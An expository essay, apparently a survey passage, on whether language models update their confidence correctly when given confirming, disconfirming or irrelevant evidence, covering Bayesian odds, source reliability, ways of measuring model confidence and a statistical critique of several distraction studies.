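# How language models update on confirming, disconfirming and irrelevant evidence, and on the reliability of its source

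## Evidential relations and ways of measuring a model's belief

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots run on language models and often answer questions using material they are given, such as search results, an email, an encyclopedia article or an anonymous post. Some of that material supports a given answer, some counts against it, and some is irrelevant. Sources also vary in reliability, from nearly always right to little better than chance. A careful human reader considers both the evidence and its source when deciding how confident to be, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models do the same.

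Such an experiment needs a standard for how confidence should change. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities, supplies one. Bayesian epistemologists call a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1, a credence, and they have worked out in some detail how a credence should respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), the earliest direct study, took its criteria from this literature and applied them to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash.

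### Confirmation, disconfirmation and irrelevance

Call the statement in question the hypothesis, $H$, and a new piece of information the evidence, $E$. Write $\theta$ for the background, meaning everything the reasoner already knows or assumes. The prior, $P(H \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior, $P(H \mid E, \theta)$, is its probability afterwards. Then:

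- $E$ confirms $H$ if $P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$;
- $E$ disconfirms $H$ if $P(H \mid E, \theta) < P(H \mid \theta)$;
- $E$ is irrelevant to $H$ if $P(H \mid E, \theta) = P(H \mid \theta)$.

Kim and colleagues tested models against these three standard conditions. The same three appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) and in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000), a discussion piece in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

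In ordinary speech "confirmed" often means "established", but philosophers distinguish this from another sense, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis by making it more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation illustrates the difference with a rare disease. To put numbers on it, suppose one person in a thousand has the disease, and a positive test result is nineteen times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one. A positive result confirms the disease because it raises the probability nearly nineteenfold, but that probability is still below 2%. Similarly, if a language model's confidence in a claim is 0.95 after it reads a passage, we can't tell whether the passage confirmed the claim unless we know the model's confidence beforehand.

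How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on background knowledge. A wet pavement confirms that it has rained, but it may give me almost no evidence of rain if I already know that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. Philosophers call the limiting case the problem of old evidence. Once a reasoner is certain of a fact, learning it again changes nothing, so the fact can no longer confirm any hypothesis in the sense above. This complicates experiments on language models, whose background includes whatever they absorbed in training. An experimenter who supplies a textbook passage may be repeating something that the model's answers already reflect, in which case it could be correct for those answers to stay the same.

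### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The three inequalities fix a direction. To find out how far a credence should move, we need Bayes' theorem, and its most convenient version uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. In odds form the theorem is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)},$$

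where $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false and I have left the background $\theta$ unwritten. The last factor is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 means confirmation, a ratio below 1 disconfirmation, and a ratio of exactly 1 irrelevance.

Suppose I think there is a 0.30 chance that the local library is open today. Its lights are on 80% of the time when it is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. I walk past and see the lights on. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71 and the probability rises to 0.63. If the lights were off, the ratio would be 0.20/0.80 = 1/4 and the probability would fall to 0.10. If I only see a bus go by, and buses pass equally often on open and closed days, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.30.

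Two constraints follow, and an experimenter can check both without knowing whether the library is open. First, if lit windows confirm the hypothesis, dark windows must disconfirm it, so a reasoner whose credence goes up either way has made a mistake. Second, the prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each observation. Here the lights had a 0.38 chance of being on, and 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30, which is the prior.

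How strong a piece of evidence appears depends on how its strength is measured. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior of 0.30 by 33 percentage points, but it raises a prior of 0.95 by less than four, to 0.987. By the difference between posterior and prior, which *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* describes as the most standard measure, the evidence is much weaker in the second case. By the likelihood ratio, it is equally strong in both. A third measure divides the rise by the distance between the prior and 1, which makes the evidence stronger at 0.95 (74%) than at 0.30 (47%). Philosophers have defended each of these measures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on confirmation lists arguments whose conclusions depend on which one a writer picks. When an experimenter reports that a model moved by so many points, the figure means little without the prior it started from.

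### Reports from a source of known reliability

In the library example, the lights are as reliable as a witness who is right 80% of the time. The same reasoning gives the simplest rule for evidence from a source.

Let a source answer yes or no to the question whether $H$ is true, and let it be right with probability $r$ whichever answer is the true one. If $H$ is true, the source says yes with probability $r$. If $H$ is false, the source says yes only by making an error, which has probability $1-r$. So

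$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid H)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \neg H)} = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

and by the same argument the likelihood ratio of a "no" is $(1-r)/r$. From a prior of 0.30, the rule gives these credences:

| The source is right | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 19 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 66% of the time | 1.94 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
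| 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

A source that is right half the time carries no information about a yes/no question, so its report should leave the credence unchanged. A source that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, provided one treats its report as evidence for the opposite answer.

After a "yes" from a source that is right 95% of the time, one should be 95% confident only if the prior was 0.50. With a prior of 0.30, the correct confidence is 0.89, and with a prior of 0.01 it is about 0.16. A model that copies the source's accuracy into its answer has therefore ignored the prior, even though its answer may look sensible.

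The rule assumes that the source is equally good at identifying true and false hypotheses. *Knowledge through social networks* makes the same assumption, with a value of 0.66 for a source considered only moderately likely to be right. Medical tests often violate this assumption, so doctors use both sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, which reduces to $r/(1-r)$ when both figures equal $r$.

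If the symmetry assumption fails, a source with a high accuracy record can be uninformative. Suppose a source answers yes to every question, and 95% of the statements it is asked about are true. It is right 95% of the time, but its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the likelihood ratio of its "yes" is 1 and hearing it should not change anyone's belief in the statement. An experimenter who tells a model only that a source "has been right 95% of the time" is relying on the model to treat the source as equally accurate on true and false statements. I think that is the natural reading, but it is an extra assumption.

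How far a report should move a belief also depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a question has four options, a source names the right one half the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other three. If option A is correct, the source names it with probability 0.50; if A is wrong, the source names it with probability 0.50/3, or about 0.17. The likelihood ratio is 3, so somebody who began with 0.25 on each option should now put 0.50 on A. The claim that a 50% source warrants no update therefore applies only to yes/no questions, and it would be unfair to mark a model down for updating in the four-option case. These calculations assume that $r$ is known. When it is not, a surprising report should lower one's trust in the source as well as change one's belief in the hypothesis, which makes the calculation harder.

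### Direction, amount and the correct answer

After a model reads some evidence, an experimenter can check whether its credence moved in the right direction, whether it moved by the right amount, and whether the model ended up with the correct answer. A model can easily pass one of these checks and fail another.

Scoring by accuracy can rank a perfect Bayesian below models that update too little or not at all. In the earlier example, with a prior of 0.30 and a 95% reliable source, if $H$ is false but the source makes one of its rare errors and says yes, a perfect Bayesian moves from 0.30 to 0.89. That is the right update, but it leaves the Bayesian confident of something false. A model that ignored the report would stay at 0.30 and correctly answer "no". A model that moved only to 0.35 would also answer "no", even though its update was in the right direction but far too small.

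This matters because many experiments deliberately give models false information. Kim and colleagues took the passages that support the correct answers in existing question sets and replaced every sentence with a false counterpart. A model that believes such a passage will lower its credence in the correct answer, and its accuracy will fall. The fall shows that the passage had an effect, but it doesn't by itself show that the model updated badly, since a reader with no independent knowledge of the subject and good reason to trust the passage should also have lowered their credence. To call the update an error, we need to know how much evidence the model already had and how reliable it had reason to think the passage was.

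Some studies measure only the direction in which a model's belief moves. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested a range of models, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, on everyday situations. Each item has a hypothesis about a scene, one extra sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely, and another that makes it less likely. Human annotators labelled the direction of each sentence's effect but not how large it should be, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved too much or too little.

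The score in that experiment, directional movement, is the posterior minus the prior, with the sign reversed for the weakening sentence, averaged over the pair. If a model starts at 60%, goes to 80% after the strengthening sentence and to 35% after the weakening one, its score is the average of 20 and 25, or 22.5 points. The prior cancels out of this average, leaving half the distance between the two posteriors, so the score can be positive even when the model moves the wrong way on one sentence. A model that starts at 40% and goes to 80% after the strengthening sentence and to 50% after the weakening one scores 15 points, although the weakening sentence raised its figure. Jhang also reports how often such reversals occur.

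Judging whether a model updates by the right amount requires a task where the right answer follows from the set-up. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a coin of unknown bias. An observer who at first regards every bias as equally probable, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, should assign a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next toss. This gives 0.70 after 6 heads in 8 tosses and 0.74 after 48 heads in 64, a similar credence based on eight times as much evidence. If the next toss lands tails, the first credence should fall from 0.70 to 0.64, but the second only from 0.74 to 0.73. Similar credences can therefore require quite different updates, and we can't distinguish these cases from a single measurement of a model's confidence.

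### Getting a number out of a model

In these experiments, a model's "belief" is whatever number a procedure measures from its behaviour. The word is convenient because the Bayesian rules are rules about belief, but these numbers may not be credences at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that bets and payments for accurate forecasts, the usual ways of getting people to report their credences honestly, fail with a model that cannot collect the money. They also allow that models may have no beliefs.

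The most direct way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. The number it writes is its verbalized confidence, so a reply of "Probability: 70%" gives a verbalized confidence of 0.70. This method works with any model that follows instructions and requires no access to the model's internals. One drawback is that the answers cluster in a narrow range. Jhang cites earlier findings by Xiong and colleagues that verbalized confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. If a model starts at 100%, its stated confidence can't rise, so confirming evidence will appear to have no effect.

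It also matters whether the probability is for a fixed hypothesis or for the model's current guess. Jhang prompts the model for the probability that one statement is true, with and without the extra sentence, so the hypothesis stays fixed. Kim and colleagues prompt it for its best guess at an answer and the probability that this guess is correct, so the guess itself can change. Suppose a model is asked what the moon's gravity causes on earth. It first answers "tides" with 0.80 and then, after a misleading passage, "earthquakes" with 0.80. Its reported confidence is unchanged, but its credence in "tides" has dropped from 0.80 to at most 0.20, if both figures reflect its beliefs. The definitions of confirmation and disconfirmation apply directly only to credence in a fixed hypothesis.

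Experimenters can measure a model's belief from its token probabilities, without relying on what the model writes about itself. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the experimenter reads off the probabilities of the possible answers. If "yes" gets 0.56 and "no" gets 0.14, with the rest spread over other words, then "yes" has 0.56/0.70 = 0.80 of the probability that went to the two answers. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses this method for the coin, comparing the probabilities of the letters H and T as the next token. The result can be compared directly with the formula.

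The method is messier for open questions. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score low. Synonyms also split the probability between them. A model that gives "car" 0.50 and "automobile" 0.30 looks unsure, even though most of its uncertainty is about wording.

Sampling confidence is the share of runs that produce a model's most frequent answer when the experimenter asks it the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. If ten runs give "tides" seven times, "waves" twice and "currents" once, the sampling confidence is 0.70. Kim and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to group answers that meant the same thing before counting. This deals with the synonym problem, but the measure then depends on GPT-4o's grouping. It also depends on the amount of randomness. With none, every run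 would give the same answer and sampling confidence would be 1, however weak the model's belief.

These procedures can give very different results for the same model on the same questions. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset with no supporting evidence, its average confidence was 0.92 by verbal report, 0.35 by token probability and 0.51 by sampling. It got only 24% to 30% of them right, probably because the prompts asked for the answer without any working.

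Part of such a gap can come from the definitions alone. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, sampling confidence will settle near 0.6, the share of the top answer. If the experimenter instead draws one answer at random each time and records its token probability, the average is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. This difference in definition does not explain a verbal figure of 0.92, but it does make raw confidence levels a poor basis for comparison across methods.

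A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence 0.70, about 70% are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers usually compute it by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.90 and ten at 0.50, and gets seven right in each group. Both gaps are 0.20, so the ECE is 0.20. Average confidence and accuracy over all twenty answers are both 0.70, so comparing only these overall averages would not reveal the miscalibration.

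When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. For example, on GSM8K problems without evidence, GPT-3.5-turbo reported an average confidence of 0.74 and got 7.8% of the answers right, for an ECE of 0.662.

A low ECE is desirable, but ECE is measured across many answers and doesn't test updating. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and writes "70%" after every answer, whatever passage comes with the question, has an ECE of zero.

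## Question-answering experiments that change the evidence

Many question-answering datasets pair each question and its correct answer with a text that supports the answer. This makes updating easy to study. Experimenters can ask a model a question with no passage, ask it again with the supporting passage, and ask once more after falsifying the passage or swapping it for another. Kim and colleagues did this and concluded that models respond properly to evidence that supports an answer, but not to evidence that counts against it or is irrelevant. The first half of this conclusion is plausible, but the measure and statistical test they used cannot support the second.

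### The two tasks

The questions come from three datasets. SciQ contains school science questions, each with a short supporting paragraph. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with documents that contain the answers. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and its supporting text is a worked solution rather than a passage. Kim and colleagues call the supporting text "golden evidence".

In the first task, the confirmation task, Kim and colleagues compared a model's confidence without a passage to its confidence with one of six kinds of passage. Golden evidence should confirm the correct answer. Conflicting evidence, which replaces every sentence of the golden passage with a false counterpart, should disconfirm it. Irrelevant evidence should make no difference. They varied how closely the irrelevant passages related to the question, and took some from another field.

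They call the other three kinds contradictory, incomplete and coincidental, and it is harder to say in advance how a good reasoner would respond to these. An incomplete passage may or may not still contain the sentence that settles the question. A reader of a contradictory passage should update towards whichever half they have more reason to trust, but has no reason to update if they trust both equally. A reader should ignore a coincidental link between a passage and an answer, provided they can tell that it is a coincidence. Models' responses to such passages are worth recording, but marking them right or wrong requires first working out the likelihood ratio for each passage.

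The prompt includes the instruction to answer "based on the evidence". The results below are Kim and colleagues' figures for the verbalized confidence of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

Their second task varies the strength of evidence by using passages whose sources appear more or less reliable. The prediction is that the model will be more confident after reading a passage from a source that appears more reliable. The wording of the passages also changes with the source, which makes the results harder to interpret than those of the first task.

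On the confirmation task, golden evidence raised the models' average confidence. Conflicting evidence did not lower it by a statistically significant amount, and irrelevant passages lowered both confidence and accuracy when they should have changed neither. Kim and colleagues conclude that models satisfy the condition for confirmation but violate those for disconfirmation and irrelevance.

### Confidence in an answer that can change

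The confidence score in this experiment is for the model's current answer. A model can therefore abandon its first answer without any change in the score, as in the example of "tides" and "earthquakes". If the model is more confident in the new answer than it was in the old one, the score rises, which looks like a failure to respond to disconfirming evidence.

Even a perfect Bayesian could fail a test scored this way. Take a yes/no question on which the reasoner favours "yes" with probability $p$ above one half, and write $o = p/(1-p)$ for the odds. Evidence against "yes" has a likelihood ratio $L$ below 1 and reduces the odds to $oL$. If the odds fall below 1, the reasoner switches to "no" and reports its confidence in that. The reported figure is then lower than before only when

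$$\frac{1}{o^2} < L < 1.$$

With $p = 0.70$, the odds are 2.33 and the lower limit is 0.18. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers the credence in "yes" to 0.37, so the reasoner says "no" with confidence 0.63, and reported confidence falls by 0.07. Stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1/9, lowers the credence in "yes" to 0.21, so the reasoner says "no" with confidence 0.79, and reported confidence rises by 0.09. Under this measure, weak evidence against an answer can therefore count as disconfirmation, while strong evidence against the same answer counts as confirmation.

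Averages over many questions can hide this. For example, a model might first answer 100 questions with a confidence of 0.80 each. False passages then lead it to switch on 60 of them, with a confidence of 0.90 in the new answers, while on the other 40 it keeps its answer and its confidence drops to 0.60. Average confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, but average credence in the original answers falls from 0.80 to at most 0.30.

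Analysing only the questions on which the model kept its answer would not correct the figure. In this example, it would show a fall of 0.20 when the true fall is at least 0.50, because it leaves out the questions on which the passage had the largest effect. The experimenter needs to ask the model, after it has read the passage, how probable its first answer is. Failing that, switch rates would help, but Kim and colleagues do not report them.

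The passages also do not match the score, because a conflicting passage is evidence against the correct answer, while the score starts from the model's own first answer, which may be wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo got so few GSM8K problems right without evidence that, in more than nine cases out of ten, the false passage contradicted an answer the model had not given. If the model guessed 35 when the correct answer was 48, a falsified solution leading to 52 gave it no reason to become less confident in whatever it said next.

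This complicates the favourable result as well. When a model starts with a wrong answer, golden evidence should disconfirm that answer and confirm another. A rise in reported confidence might mean that the model became surer of its original answer, or that it switched from a wrong answer it held weakly to a right one it holds strongly. Both are sensible responses to a good passage, so the finding that golden evidence helps probably holds. But the rise in confidence doesn't measure $P(H \mid E) - P(H)$ for any single $H$.

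### Six averages and a p-value

Kim and colleagues tested the change in confidence for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the evidence had no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this is below 0.05. Each model answered a large number of questions, but the test does not use the individual answers. It compares six averages, one for each combination of the three datasets and two models, with six others. (Anyone checking these against the paper should know that one block of its main results carries the label GPT-3.5-turbo but holds GPT-4o's figures for SciQ.)

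With conflicting evidence, five of the six averages fell by 0.02 to 0.05. The sixth, for GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, rose by 0.19. The p-value for the comparison is 0.99, but a high p-value is not strong evidence that the false passages made no difference.

The p-value of 0.99 is compatible with false passages lowering average confidence in five of the six cases, because the single rise was large enough to offset the five falls. A paired t-test, the usual test for before-and-after figures, compares the average change with the variation among the changes. If the five falls averaged 0.035, they would total 0.175, and the rise of 0.19 would more than cancel them. The average change would then be +0.0025 and the p-value about 0.95. If the falls totalled exactly 0.19, the average change would be zero and the p-value 1.

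The conclusion depends heavily on that exception. Without it, any five falls between 0.02 and 0.05 would give a p-value of roughly 0.01 or less in the same kind of test. This does not establish that the models obeyed the disconfirmation condition, because an analyst should not discard an inconvenient number after seeing it. But the conclusion is weakly supported if removing one of six numbers reverses it.

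The changing hypothesis causes the most trouble in this exception. GPT-3.5-turbo began with an average confidence of 0.74 in answers that were nearly all wrong, and it could not show its working. The falsified solution then gave it a calculation to follow. Its confidence rose to about 0.93, probably because it replaced its guess with the number the passage led to, although confirming this would require the individual answers.

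Six averages would give the test little power even without an outlier. A test that counts only the direction of each change, and assumes that rises and falls are equally likely by chance, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22 for five falls out of six. Only six out of six would bring it below 0.05, to 0.03. Comparing each question with itself before and after the passage would give the test far more power. It would also address the problem that the conflicting passages cover fewer questions than the baseline does. If the models were unusually confident or unusually hesitant on the missing questions, the average could shift even if no model's confidence changed on any question.

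These results don't show that the models respond correctly to disconfirming evidence either. A drop in confidence of a few hundredths is small when every sentence of a passage contradicts the correct answer. It could come from a model that hardly updates, or from one that accepts the passages too readily, often switching answers and being just as confident in the new ones. These are nearly opposite failings, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

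### Irrelevant passages and the instruction to use them

Confidence and accuracy both fell when the passages were irrelevant, so this result doesn't have the same problem of cancellation. A change in how the models express confidence can't explain the fall in accuracy. On some questions they must have replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one, which was a mistake if the passage had no bearing on the question.

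It is less clear how much of the mistake is due to the model, because the prompt included an instruction to answer on the basis of the evidence. If the question is about the liver and the paragraph is about volcanoes, a model that follows this instruction literally has nothing to answer from. It may pick something out of the paragraph, or give its usual answer with a low probability because the paragraph does not support it. Both responses would lower the averages. In the second case, the probability may reflect how well the paragraph supports the answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

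People also assume that a questioner supplies a text for a reason. A pupil who finds a paragraph about volcanoes printed above an exam question about the liver may wonder if she has misread the question. Her confidence in her answer could reasonably drop a little, although the paragraph contains no information about livers. The paragraph's content has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the fact that someone offered it as evidence may have a different ratio.

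An experiment with four conditions could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the passage. Half of the prompts would contain an irrelevant passage. Within each half, some prompts would tell the model to rely on the evidence, and the others would tell it to answer from everything it knows and use any supplied text only if it helps. If the drop appeared only under the first wording, the instruction would be responsible. Kim and colleagues give no separate prompt for the questions without a passage, so their baseline does not show the effect of the instruction alone.

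The drop was smaller when the passage came from another field. Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign that the degree of irrelevance matters, and offer it as part of the explanation for the models' departures from the Bayesian conditions. But irrelevance has no degrees by definition, because a likelihood ratio either equals 1 or does not. Passages vary instead in how easily a reader could mistake them for something useful. For example, a paragraph about the kidneys offers several plausible wrong answers to a question about the liver, while one about medieval trade offers none. A passage from a nearby topic may also carry some information, such as the level of detail the questioner wants, and then it is not strictly irrelevant.

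### Showing that a passage made no difference

Irrelevant evidence poses a statistical problem of its own, because the correct behaviour is no change. If an experimenter finds no significant difference in confidence with and without an irrelevant passage, this does not show that the model ignored the passage, because a test can also miss a real difference when the data are few or noisy.

Suppose six averages change by −0.15, −0.10, −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.07 when the experimenter adds irrelevant text. The average change is −0.04, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.28, well short of statistical significance. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of average changes reasonably compatible with these data, runs from −0.12 to +0.04, which includes both no effect and a drop of twelve percentage points.

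An equivalence test checks whether the data are strong enough to rule out a change that would matter. Before looking at the data, the experimenter chooses a margin within which a change would be too small to matter, say 0.05 in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the true change lies outside this margin. The experimenter usually runs two one-sided tests, one against a true change of −0.05 or lower and one against +0.05 or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that the change is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

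For the six averages above, the 90% interval runs from −0.11 to +0.03, so the test does not show equivalence. The data are not enough to tell whether the passage mattered.

If 1,000 individual questions show an average change of −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so the change is significant in an ordinary test. It also lies inside the margin, so the change is negligible in an equivalence test, and the two results are compatible. The model would fail a strict reading of the irrelevance condition, but few of its users would care.

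Choosing the margin is a matter of judgement, and it has to suit the scale. A move from 0.50 to 0.54 leaves a reader about as uncertain as before, whereas a move from 0.95 to 0.99, also four points, increases the odds more than fivefold, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. For confident models it would make more sense to set the margin in odds.

The average change in confidence can miss strong reactions to irrelevant text. If such text raises confidence by 0.30 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.30 on the rest, the average change is zero, even though the model is reacting strongly to text it should ignore. The experimenter should therefore also measure the size of each change regardless of its sign. If the model's output involves some randomness, these sizes will not be zero even when the passage has no effect, so the experimenter should also ask the same questions twice without a passage and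 measure how much confidence changes between runs. Requiring that an irrelevant passage change confidence no more than a repeat run does is a fairly demanding test.

### Distracting text in arithmetic problems

Researchers were studying irrelevant text before anyone framed it as a question about Bayesian updating. These older studies measure accuracy, mainly to test whether a sentence that cannot affect the solution makes a model get it wrong. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 problems from GSM8K and made many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence per version. They checked by hand that the additions left the answers unchanged.

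In one problem, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months at $8 a bar, and the model has to work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With one prompting method, the model multiplied the price of the soap by the neighbour's ten months and then by twelve, and answered $960. With another, it answered $96 without using the neighbour's figure.

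Shi and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002. When the prompt showed it how to reason step by step, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an extra sentence. For 6% of the 100 problems, it solved every version they tested. The 95.0% is somewhat inflated, because they had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve. Some of those successes may have been lucky, and even a harmless rewording might have undone a few. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because the size of the drop depended heavily on what the added sentence said.

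Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentences were on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when they were on a different topic. Mentioning someone connected with a character in the problem, such as a neighbour or a sister, also lowered accuracy more than mentioning a stranger (68.3% against 76.6%). Text does more damage when it resembles the material the model needs, which matches the smaller drop that Kim and colleagues saw with passages from another field.

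Shi and colleagues also found that the instruction affects accuracy. They began the prompt with two sentences, one saying that the task was to solve school maths problems and one telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. The first sentence alone made no significant difference, so the gain came from the permission to ignore information. If permission to ignore text reduces its effect, an order to answer from the text might well increase it. The prompt is therefore a plausible cause of the irrelevance result, though the models and tasks are different.

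They also ran each altered problem 20 times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, the correct answer appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. So when the irrelevant sentence distracted the model, it usually moved some probability away from the correct answer without eliminating it. A single run can't show this because it gives only one answer, right or wrong.

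### Irrelevant text in later models

Newer experiments control the added material more tightly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs in which each step of the solution is a node, so that they could add a chosen number of useless facts at known places. The additions still affected both the steps the models chose and the arithmetic within those steps. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on kinds of problem absent from the training.

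*Llama See, Llama Do* tackles the measurement problem that troubles Kim and colleagues' study, since it follows the correct answer throughout. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports the logit of the correct answer's token, which is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores of all tokens into probabilities. Irrelevant sentences and random tokens lowered this score by a small but statistically significant amount in the models tested, except in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's model trained to follow instructions. A lower logit does not always mean a lower probability. The probability of token $i$ is

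$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is its logit and the sum runs over all tokens. If extra text lowered every logit by the same amount, the probabilities would not change at all. So the result shows that the text had an effect inside the model, and one would need the other logits to know how far the model's credence moved.

The same experiment includes text that only looks irrelevant. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had to complete the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations were "love" and "football". When the phrase was preceded by a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the top continuations became "Spanish", "Spain" and the beginning of "Castilian". The added sentence contains nothing about Argentina, but it indicates that "language" is meant literally, which is evidence for a reader who was unsure.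 A researcher who labelled the sentence irrelevant would be wrong to mark the model down for changing its answer.

In the broadest recent test, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues used eleven existing test sets covering reasoning, questions about supplied documents, tool use and certain behavioural tendencies. They ran each set in four forms: unaltered, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that another language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed the 2.7% of the data in which the added text might have helped. All seven models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The scores below are averages over the eleven sets for four of them.

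| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

All the models did worse with any of the three additions. Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80%, from 32.4 to 6.3 in the last row. They use the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, the drop is about 45%. They also argue that random text is enough to disturb a model's behaviour on a test of social bias, citing Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5, but their results table lists the 60.5 under hard negatives. The score was 90.0 with a random document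 and 84.0 with a random chat, so unrelated text did lower it, but by much less.

Of the eleven question sets, GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, is the closest to Kim and colleagues' science questions. A random document reduced Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on GPQA-Diamond from 84.4 to 72.0, DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 81.6 to 76.5 and gpt-oss-120b's from 78.2 to 75.3. On another set, SealQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell only from 65.6 to 65.1. These models date from 2025 and developers have since released stronger ones, so the sizes of these drops may be out of date. The results do show that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2023, and that writing out long chains of reasoning did not remove it.

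Long reasoning may even add to the distraction. Lee and colleagues found that the more closely the added text resembled the question, the lower the accuracy and the longer the reasoning. The length of the added text doesn't explain the longer reasoning, since longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs. They infer that a model spends effort checking text that looks relevant and sometimes reasons its way into using it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that distracting text in the question also lengthened the reasoning of four vision-language models and reduced their accuracy. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason generally mention irrelevant parts of an image more often than the models they were built from, and do so more often in wrong answers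 than in right ones. This doesn't prove that the distraction caused the errors, since a model might mention an object in order to dismiss it.

Only one of Lee and colleagues' measurements deals with confidence. They added between zero and ten distractors to each question and calculated the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors, and they interpreted this as falling confidence. Kim and colleagues also found a drop in confidence, in their case written confidence, but the two results are hard to compare. The entropy test used only hard negatives, which may contain misleading suggestions and so count as evidence against the correct answer. Entropy was also calculated from the ten most uncertain tokens in each output, so a model that is sure of its answer but unsure how to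 phrase an intermediate step would score as uncertain.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed success. A prompting method designed to help models find what they need in a large body of text slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's average with random chat histories, from 34.8 to 32.6. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, simply telling a model that it could ignore irrelevant information had helped. Fine-tuning on worked examples lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 21.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised the score to 39.2 with a reward for correct answers, and to 40.8 with an added reward for picking out the useful information. These scores measure only accuracy, however, and a model could become more accurate amid irrelevant text while that text continued to raise and lower its stated confidence.

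## Before-and-after tests on one fixed statement

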